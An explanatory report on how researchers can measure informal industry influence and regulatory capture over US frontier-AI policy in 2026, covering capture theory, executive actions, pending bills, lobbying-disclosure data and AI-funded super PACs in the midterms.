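# Measuring informal industry influence over technology policy when no regulator exists

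## Capture, influence and a policy field without a regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Most research on capture concerns agencies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, that carry out a statute and keep extensive records of rules, inspections and penalties. Companies also shape policy where no such agency exists, by talking to legislators and presidential advisers, paying for research, sitting on advisory bodies and arguing their case in public. Informal influence, meaning influence that does not pass through an agency's recorded procedures, is much harder to measure.

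AI policy in the United States is the main current example. As of December 2026, the country has no dedicated federal regulator for frontier models (the most capable AI systems), and the largest developers settle much of what they will do about safety directly with the White House.

### What capture means

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The definition is deliberately strict. It excludes single favourable decisions and rules that merely suit the industry, because bureaucratic drift, coincidence, error or good policy can also benefit companies. Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent will make scholars miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are currently far more common. Their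 definition covers lawmaking as well as the work of agencies, so it can apply to AI, where legislators and the president make most of the decisions.

The older account of capture is narrower. George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. His examples included state weight limits for trucks and the licensing of occupations. On this view, firms want rules because rules keep rivals out and prices up. Stigler also proposed inferring a law's intended effects from who actually gains and loses. The flaw, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out in a passage Carpenter and Moss quote with approval, is that any regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

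Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for industry pressure that weakens, delays or prevents regulation. One of their examples is preemption, in which national law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that states could not apply their own mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders. In the book's closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that corrosive pressure is now probably a good deal more common than industry efforts to expand regulation.

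Corrosive capture is hard to diagnose when elected politicians do the deregulating. Carpenter and Moss suggest that deregulation with voters' approval will meet their definition less often than deregulation an agency starts by itself. Axios's *Trump's shadow AI policy* noted that Trump's administration had begun with a promise that government would not obstruct AI companies. When such an administration declines to regulate, it may be obeying the companies or keeping its promise, and the outcome looks the same in both cases.

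"Cultural capture", a term from the legal scholar James Kwak, occurs when officials absorb an industry's outlook so thoroughly that they believe they serve the public by advancing the industry's agenda. It involves no bribe or promise of a job. Moss and Carpenter take the idea seriously but require as much evidence for it as for other forms of capture. Intellectual fashions change for many reasons, so Moss and Carpenter count a change as capture only if firms deliberately sought it for private gain and it harmed the public.

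### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning an account that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

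Few well-known cases of capture pass this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railroad regulator. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it aged, and thought it wiser to use the commission than to destroy it. His letter shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture, though generations of scholars have quoted it as proof that the railroads captured their regulator.

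The evidence for capture is even weaker in a case from 1927, when the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band and so spared existing stations new competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the historical record and found essentially no evidence of the quiet pressure from stations that later writers said had produced the decision. Listeners, manufacturers and every other major group had wanted the same decision because it kept costs down and reception clear, so the stations gained without needing to push for it. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct airline regulator, the nearest thing to a complete demonstration of capture, but they think even that case falls short of showing the industry's action and intent.

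The public-interest model is the part people most often skip. Carpenter and Moss decline to choose whether to define the public interest by the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or by welfare economics. Carpenter later suggested a practical substitute in ProMarket. Researchers can take the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, and ask whether policy has departed from their intent in the industry's favour. That works tolerably well for an agency with a mandate. Where Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, researchers have to build their own benchmark, and a critic who prefers faster AI development can reject it without looking at the evidence.

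### Activity, access, influence

Accusations of capture often rest on evidence of only activity, access or influence. Activity is what companies do, such as hiring lobbyists or publishing policy papers. Access is contact with a policymaker, which may or may not change what the policymaker does. The political scientist Andreas Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, adopts an older definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants from a decision and the decision itself. Capture is influence that repeatedly turns regulation against the public interest.

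How much a group lobbies is a poor guide to its influence. Groups sometimes lobby to recruit or keep members, with little hope of changing policy. Others can influence policy with hardly any lobbying. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where the Commission, the EU's executive, is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react to any reform and write its proposals accordingly. A group that loses may also have had influence, by preventing a worse outcome that its opponents were lobbying for.

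Influence alone is not capture. Regulators of a complicated industry depend on companies for specialised information. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has argued, in a model that Moss and Carpenter summarise, that regulators' decisions can then favour the industry even when they are pursuing the public interest. Such decisions are sometimes the best available, better than banning the activity or leaving it alone. AI closely fits this description of a complicated industry. A company that persuades an official not to require an unworkable test has had influence, and the public may be better off.

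### Who holds power over frontier AI in December 2026

The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a government security review before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, highlighted section 3(c), which states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. An analysis in Just Security pointed out that a compulsory permit system would need statutory authority, and that the order invokes none.

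The government has nonetheless restricted particular models. According to the Brennan Center (2026), it barred foreigners in June from using Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's new model. Later that month, the Foundation for American Innovation reported in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request, and called the system a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reached much the same view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. "No regulator" here means that no agency has a statutory mandate over frontier models, with published rules and decisions that outsiders can check.

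The Commerce Department does have an AI safety centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press story, *AP sources* (2026), that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

In addition to the order, there is a voluntary accord, which Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top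 tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its text leaves open the possibility that Congress might one day write the steps into law.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

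Congress has not created a regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three proposals that would each set one up in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
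| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary could block release |

Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Its sponsors published an outline in November, and Beyer said in a press release that they were still seeking input on the text from experts and safety leaders (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately after enactment, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

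None of the three would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from earlier proposals. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The first FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a cosponsor, still aimed to replace a patchwork of state laws with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

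The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that New York and California had passed laws regulating frontier models, and that the US Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Existing federal agencies keep their general powers. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue AI developers, like most other companies, for unfair or deceptive practices such as false claims about safety, but this power does not let it license models.

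In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, and can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and impose fines. These powers come from the AI Act, which the legal research institute LawAI describes as the first comprehensive legal framework built specifically for AI. Companies lobby in Brussels too, but researchers can compare the office's decisions with its legal duty.

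### What goes missing, and where to look instead

Before a US agency issues a rule, it usually has to publish a draft, take public comments and respond to the important ones, and companies can challenge the final rule in court. Moss and Carpenter list these procedures among the defences against capture, along with cost-benefit review by the White House's regulatory office. The procedures also help researchers, who can compare the draft with the final rule, read what each company asked for in between, and see which requests the agency accepted and why.

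Enforcement also leaves a record. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied how the federal mine-safety agency responded to mining accidents, and found that political appointees measurably affected its actions, beyond the industry's influence. Separating those two causes requires a long series of comparable decisions, but in frontier AI there have been only a handful of interventions since June, each directed at a particular company.

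For AI in the United States, the evidence has to come from less orderly sources, such as stalled bills and leaked company drafts. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Industry resistance could explain that, but so could a crowded calendar or disagreement among members. Company drafts are more informative when they become public. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, and Hashim (2026), in the opinion piece *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The leak establishes that Anthropic was active and had access to lawmakers. The three proposals now before Congress show little sign that its draft prevailed, though outsiders cannot tell what they would have contained without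 it.

According to the lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign an earlier version of Executive Order 14409 on 21 May and rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, writes that the official concern was American competitiveness and that the main change was a cut in the review window from 90 days to 30. Developers in a hurry would presumably welcome the shorter window, and Sacks reportedly helped to bring it about. But his objection is not evidence of what any company asked for, and a claim of capture would also need an argument that 90 days served the public better than 30.

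Voluntary commitments raise a similar difficulty. The six companies settled the December dates when they met Trump's task force on AI, according to Stan. Without the drafts, an outsider cannot tell whether a company removed a deadline for finishing the audits or nobody proposed one.

Influence is hardest to measure when government publishes nothing or does nothing. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered and who had access to it. In other cases, no document exists, even in secret. Dür warns that a study of the European Commission's published proposals will understate the influence of lobbying, because it omits whatever lobbyists stopped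 before the Commission made a proposal. Government may also hold back without being asked, because officials want investment and avoid what might deter it. Political scientists call this structural power. At the signing of the accord, Trump repeatedly praised the executives for the growth their technology would bring.

### Three routes to measuring influence

Dür groups the available methods into three types. Process tracing uses documents and interviews to reconstruct a decision step by step and test what caused it. It can rule out rival explanations, but secret lobbying leaves gaps in the evidence that a strict researcher may mistake for an absence of influence. Attributed influence means asking participants or expert observers who had influence. Their answers can cover every channel, but they record perceptions, which respondents may have reasons to misreport. A trade association may exaggerate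 its power to impress members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Preference attainment compares the outcome with what each group wanted. It can detect influence that nobody observed, but it can also credit a group with an outcome that public opinion or some other force produced. Because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, Dür recommends combining methods, but concedes that this leaves open what to conclude when they disagree.

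## Lobbying registers and what they miss

Lobbying registers supply the most regular evidence of industry activity. In the United States, paid lobbyists report their clients and the amounts paid every quarter, whether or not an agency regulates those clients. AI companies therefore leave the same kind of record as drug companies or airlines. These records show lobbying activity and give a rough indication of access, but researchers need evidence from outside the register to measure influence.

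### How the Lobbying Disclosure Act produces data

Congress passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act in 1995. It applies to "lobbyists", a narrower group than the people who try to sway government for a living. Under the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbyist is someone who

- works for a client for pay;
- makes more than one lobbying contact for that client; and
- spends at least 20% of the time worked for that client on lobbying, over any three-month period.

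A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic message to a "covered official" about legislation, federal policy or similar matters. Research and planning count towards the 20% if the person doing the work intends it, at the time, for use in such contacts.

Registration also depends on a money test. A lobbying firm must register for a client that pays, or is expected to pay, more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. An organisation with in-house lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. The thresholds rose from $3,000 and $14,000 in 2025, but according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025), they matter only to organisations that lobby very little. The contact and time tests usually decide who registers.

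The guidance gives the example of a company with no lobbyists, where one employee spends a quarter of her time on a legislative issue and contacts her local congressman in June. The company does not have to register yet. In August her supervisor tells her to follow up, and the second contact makes her a lobbyist. The company then has 45 days to register. An executive who contacts twenty officials does not become a lobbyist if he spends only a tenth of his time on lobbying.

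Covered officials include the president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the heads of departments, lower-ranking political appointees, and members of Congress and their staff. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered, so an AI developer that discusses test methods with career staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre is probably not making a lobbying contact. Conversations that a federal contract requires are also exempt, which helps developers that sell to the government, but arguing about policy or seeking a new contract is not exempt.

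Filers use three forms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits lobbying disclosure for Congress each year, describes their contents in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026).

| Form | When | What filers report | What the form omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD-1 | On registering a client | The client, lobbyists' earlier government posts, and other organisations that pay over $5,000 a quarter and help to direct the lobbying | Companies that merely pay dues to a trade association |
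| LD-2 | Every quarter | Lobbyists' names, general issue codes, a description of specific issues, the chambers of Congress and agencies lobbied, and total income or expenses to the nearest $10,000 | Which officials the lobbyists contacted and when, the position they took, and the spending on each issue |
| LD-203 | Twice a year | Contributions of $200 or more to federal candidates and party committees, and payments to inaugural committees, presidential libraries and events honouring officials | Any connection between a payment and an issue |

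When a company with its own lobbyists also hires an outside firm, the firm must report the fee as income and the company must include the same fee in its reported expenses. Anyone who adds up all the filings that mention the company therefore counts the fee twice.

### How accurate the filings are

GAO drew a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from the 71,497 filed for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, excluding reports with no activity or with less than $5,000. Its auditors interviewed the filers and asked for supporting documents. Filers could document income or expenses for an estimated 94% of reports, issue codes for 87% and the full list of lobbyists for 80%, each with a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. About 2% of the documented amounts were off by $10,000 or more. A missing document does not prove an error, because the law does not require lobbyists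 to keep any.

The register is less reliable for tracing former officials, because an estimated 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government post. GAO also compared 160 contribution reports with the Federal Election Commission's records and estimated that 7% of all such reports left out at least one contribution.

These are good results for spending totals, but they apply only to people who had already filed. The law does not require GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered or to check whether a report covers all the lobbying, and GAO did neither. Enforcement also starts from these existing filers. The US Attorney's Office in Washington received 12,391 referrals for missing reports covering 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 the lobbyists had filed in about 46% of those cases. The office can seek penalties of up to $200,000 per violation, or prison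 for the worst offences, but its officials reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025.

### Three measures of AI lobbying in 2025

The register has no issue code for AI. Filers choose a broad category such as taxes or defence and mention AI in the description. Anyone who wants a total for AI therefore has to search the text, and the total depends on the search terms they use.

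Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, searched House filings for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms. They found 3,570 people who had reported lobbying on these subjects at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. A lobbyist who raised AI in a single meeting therefore counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. They also found 1,024 clients and 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs. The pairs outnumber the lobbyists because many lobbyists work for several clients.

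OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in American politics, counted 774 client organisations and more than 3,500 reports in an analysis that Truthout republished as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major*. The number of reports is close to Public Citizen's figure of 3,570 only by coincidence, because Public Citizen was counting people. Public Citizen's wider search terms probably account for some of its 250 extra clients, though 90% of its lobbyists had mentioned AI by name. The growth rate also depends on the method, with the number of clients up 423% since 2020 on OpenSecrets' count and about 225% on Public Citizen's.

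A third measure is lobbying income. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. It identified this work by keywords, including "chatbot", "GPU", "big data", "robotics" and "smart glasses". The method overstates AI lobbying because it counts the whole fee on any matching report, even if the report lists other issues, but it also leaves out all filings by companies' own lobbying departments, which understates the total. Bloomberg Government reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million in all of 2025. According to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out over* (2025), the firm disclosed $790,000 for the second quarter alone, though that sum also covered lobbying on cryptocurrency and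 money-laundering rules.

Dividing the $130 million by the 3,570 lobbyists would give a meaningless average, because the head count includes in-house lobbyists whose employers' spending is not in the $130 million. Adding the 774 organisations to the 1,024 clients would also be a mistake, since the two lists must overlap heavily.

Some of the growth in reported AI lobbying is relabelling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that people who already lobbied on technology policy had probably started calling themselves AI lobbyists. OpenSecrets found large defence contractors adding AI to descriptions of missile, ship and aircraft programmes they had lobbied on for years. Keyword searches can also undercount. Tanglis and O'Grady note that their search would miss a company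 that reported lobbying on "energy infrastructure", though it may well have been lobbying on data centres. A real increase still seems likely, because spending by specialised AI companies has grown steeply and that figure does not depend on keywords.

### What the main companies spent in 2026

| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6m | $1.97m | About $7.5m together with OpenAI and Nvidia |
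| OpenAI | $1.0m | $1.2m | In the joint figure |
| Nvidia | Close to its 2025 level | Less than Anthropic | In the joint figure |
| Meta | $7.1m | $5.99m | $5.9m |

The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's third-quarter total, the highest of any large technology company. The joint figure comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

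The joint figure is hard to reconcile with the others. POGO put it 23% above the previous quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for April to June. But Anthropic and OpenAI together reported $3.17 million for those months and Nvidia spent less than Anthropic, so the three companies' total cannot have reached $5.2 million. POGO may have included related companies, or added outside firms' fees to totals that already contained them. The Albanian news site 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) gave nearly $6 million for the same companies and quarter. Spending rose on either account, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Totals also depend on which related entities are counted as part of a company. In the second quarter of 2025, OpenAI's for-profit business reported $620,000 and its nonprofit parent reported a separate $150,000.

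Meta's lead reflects both its interest in AI and the breadth of its business, since its lobbyists also work on child safety, privacy and energy. Fortune (2026) counted 86 Meta lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, while Public Citizen found 55 who worked on AI at some point in 2025. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence* (2026) put first-quarter spending by eleven technology and AI companies, together with their trade associations, at $20 million. Meta's spending equals more than a third of that.

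Anthropic's lobbying spending grew fastest, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later. The timing suggests that much of the increase was defensive and not a sign of growing influence. In early 2026 Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and its filing listed defence procurement and "acceptable use policy". In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models went offline while it negotiated. A company in trouble with the government hires lobbyists, so spending and bad outcomes can rise together. By contrast, in July 2025 Axios described Nvidia as winning major victories in Washington while spending less than other technology giants.

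### Why a total cannot be split by issue or by side

In *Feeling the Elephant*, the Substack writer cainhillier tried to sort AI lobbying filings by policy topic and found that the forms did not allow it. For example, Microsoft paid one lobbying firm $60,000 in the last quarter of 2024. A single entry covered AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Other entries covered antitrust and patents. The entries do not show how much of the $60,000 went to each subject, or whether a subject took up a whole meeting or was only mentioned in passing.

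Keyword searches do not solve the problem. "Safety" in a technology company's filing may mean protecting children online or preventing an AI system from escaping control. When cainhillier searched for "preemption", nearly all the results concerned banks, because federal override of state AI laws became a prominent issue only in mid-2025.

Lobbying registers omit the positions that lobbyists take, which is a bigger problem for a study of capture than the amounts they omit. Nvidia and Anthropic both reported lobbying on export controls in early 2026, and their filings look alike, although Anthropic had publicly called for tighter limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia had publicly argued against them. Bloomberg Government's $130 million total includes more than $1 million from the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers. The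 clients that OpenSecrets counts as lobbying on AI also include civil rights groups that lobby for rules on algorithmic discrimination.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the article also notes that companies' stances vary and that some favour more oversight. The filings cannot settle the disagreement, because an LD-2 entry is the same whether a company pushed to weaken a rule or to strengthen it. A researcher looking for corrosive capture needs to know which it did. Descriptions often name bills, so the researcher can establish that a company lobbied on a particular bill and then look for its position in letters, testimony or leaked drafts. What the company tells a senator in private may still differ from its public letter.

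### Influence outside the register

Companies can buy many services for influencing policy that are largely exempt from lobbying registration. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) lists social media influencers, former lawmakers who give clients strategic guidance, paid grassroots campaigns, public relations, polling and focus groups. Registered lobbying brought in more than $5 billion in 2025, and lobbyists told Bloomberg Law that the exempt services make up a growing part of major campaigns.

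Strategic advice can fall under the exemption. A former senator who makes no lobbying contacts does not count as a lobbyist, even if they tell a company which officials are undecided, what arguments will persuade them and when to call. An adviser who does contact officials also falls outside the definition of a lobbyist if lobbying takes up less than 20% of the time they spend on that client. The AI defence company TurbineOne uses Forbes Tate Partners, one of the top earners from AI lobbying, for advice on its message. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so, as Bloomberg Government reported, the fees stay private.

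Executives' own meetings are perhaps the largest gap in AI policy, because so many decisions rest with the president. In September 2025 Trump hosted the heads of leading technology companies at a White House dinner. A chief executive who argues for a policy there is talking to a covered official, but few chief executives spend 20% of their working time on lobbying, so their names need not appear in any filing. Because the 20% test applies to registration and not reporting, a company that has already registered should probably include the cost of such lobbying in its quarterly total, where it is combined with other salaries and fees.

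The federal register also leaves out lobbying of state governments, including those with laws on frontier models, because states keep their own records under their own definitions. It misses some attempts to influence federal decisions too. Tanglis and O'Grady describe data centre companies turning to consultations run by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which influence who pays for new power lines but do not appear in lobbying data.

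Nobody knows how much lobbying goes unregistered, and Bloomberg Government considers it impossible to quantify. This makes trends in reported spending harder to interpret. If a company moved its lobbying budget to advisers and advertising, its reported total would fall even though its effort to influence policy stayed the same.

### The European register and published meetings

The EU's Transparency Register covers a broader range of lobbying than the US act, including much of what that act exempts. The European Parliament, the Council (where national governments vote on laws) and the Commission run it jointly under a 2021 agreement. It covers activities meant to influence EU policy even when nobody contacts an official, such as communication campaigns, grassroots initiatives, commissioned research and position papers.

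No general law compels a company to register, but senior Commission officials meet only registered organisations, and Parliament requires registration for regular access to its buildings. Organisations report their lobbying costs once a year, mostly in broad bands, along with the number of staff involved and the main EU proposals they follow. They do not divide the cost among those proposals or state whether they supported them. The European data are no better than the American on these two points, which matter most for measuring influence over AI, and annual bands measure spending more coarsely than quarterly totals.

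Europe's advantage is that EU officials and legislators publish their meetings with lobbyists. Commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of Commission departments have done so since the end of 2014, and the Commission extended the duty to all its managers in 2025. Members of the European Parliament have had to do the same since late 2023. Each entry gives the date, the organisation and a short description of the subject, so a researcher can count how often AI companies and consumer groups met the officials who drafted a law, and check whether the meetings clustered before a change in the text.

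No American law requires White House officials or members of Congress to publish a comparable list. When Trump rejected the first version of his executive order on frontier models in May 2026, such a list could have shown which companies had seen his advisers that week. It would have been evidence only of access, since a log does not record what anyone asked for. Logs also miss telephone calls and chance conversations, and the EU's records omit most lobbying of national governments.

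### From spending to results

Economists have tried to connect registered lobbying spending to what Congress does. Karam Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, compiled the federal energy bills of the 2007–2008 Congress and the energy industry's lobbying on them. Checking whether heavily lobbied bills passed more often would mislead, because companies may spend on bills that are already likely to pass, or on last-ditch efforts to stop them.

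Kang therefore built a model of the contest. In the model, companies that gain from a policy and companies that lose from it each decide how much to spend, knowing that spending changes the probability of enactment. Kang then uses the actual spending and outcomes to estimate how much spending changed that probability and how much each policy was worth to the companies.

The estimated effect of lobbying on enactment was statistically significant but very small, yet the average return on lobbying was over 130%. To see how both can be true, suppose a policy is worth $500 million to a group of companies, and $100,000 of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points. The expected gain is $250,000, a return of 150%, but no one could detect such a small change in probability by observing one bill.

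Lobbying can be profitable even when it hardly ever changes the outcome, so heavy spending does not show that companies are deciding policy, and a company that usually fails to get the policy it wants has not necessarily wasted its money. The estimates do not measure whether the public gained or lost, so even a very high return is not evidence of capture.

A researcher cannot yet use the method to estimate what makes AI bills pass, because almost none do. The Congress Kang studied passed a major energy act in December 2007, so some policies succeeded while many others failed. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to an American Action Forum count cited by POGO. None of the eleven that Saxena tracked after they left committee had reached the House floor by mid-September.

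The model would also need data on how much each company spent on each bill, and on which side. Energy companies lobby mostly about energy, but Meta's total covers a dozen subjects. A wrong guess about how to divide that total, or about whether a company wanted a bill to pass, would affect every estimate. The model also assumes that companies have a fair idea of what a policy is worth to them. An oil company can estimate the value of a tax credit, but an AI developer in 2026 can hardly know what a licensing rule will cost it in 2029, when its products and competitors may be different.

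Finally, companies would have to exert influence mainly through registered lobbying of Congress. For frontier AI they probably do not, because the White House and the departments have made the important decisions since June 2026. If executives' private conversations shaped those decisions, a model based on lobbying reports would either miss the effect or attribute it to the companies' registered lobbying at the time.

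## Campaign money, close elections and access to officials

Election spending leaves a better record than lobbying in one respect. A group that pays for advertisements in a federal race has to tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) which candidate it supported or opposed. Outsiders therefore know whose side the group took, but not whether the money changed the result or whether the winner later changed policy for the donors.

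### Which election spending is public

Federal law has barred companies from giving money to candidates' campaigns since 1907. A company can instead set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects money mainly from individuals at the company and passes it to candidates. Super PACs can take unlimited sums from companies and individuals, but may not give to candidates or coordinate advertising with them. Nonprofits can also spend on elections, as long as politics is not their main purpose.

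| Route | Limit | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Company PAC gives to a candidate | $10,000 per candidate per election cycle | The PAC, the candidate and the amount |
| Super PAC buys its own advertising | None | Its donors, and the candidates it supports or opposes |
| Nonprofit buys advertising or gives to a super PAC | No fixed sum | Much of the spending, but usually not the nonprofit's donors |

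A donor who wants privacy can give to a nonprofit that funds a super PAC, and the super PAC's report will name only the nonprofit. Trade associations can conceal donors in a similar way. Their member companies pay in and keep some control over where the money goes, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Companies see up to 700% return on political investments* (2026).

Contributions are also a small part of what companies spend around elections. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele found in *Disguised Contributions to Political Campaigns* that firms constrained by the legal limits on contributions spent an additional $549,000 on lobbying per election cycle, more than 100 times the limit. Lobbying reports include this money but don't link it to an election.

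### The AI groups in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, both funded from within the AI industry, spent against each other in 2026. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, favors stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

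Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First. The company gave millions to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept. Outsiders know about the company's gift because Anthropic announced it. The condition limits how Anthropic's own money can be spent, but a gift that covers a group's other costs may free other donors' money for campaigns.

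Leading the Future's finances are harder to follow. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the Intercept investigation. Listing a new company with no history can satisfy a disclosure form but give the public very little information.

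According to a tracker run by the writer Molly White, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

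Groups like these tend to advertise their win rates, which are a poor measure of their power. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI networks modelled themselves, backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates. Measuring success by dollars is also biased, because a group spends most heavily where its candidate is in trouble.

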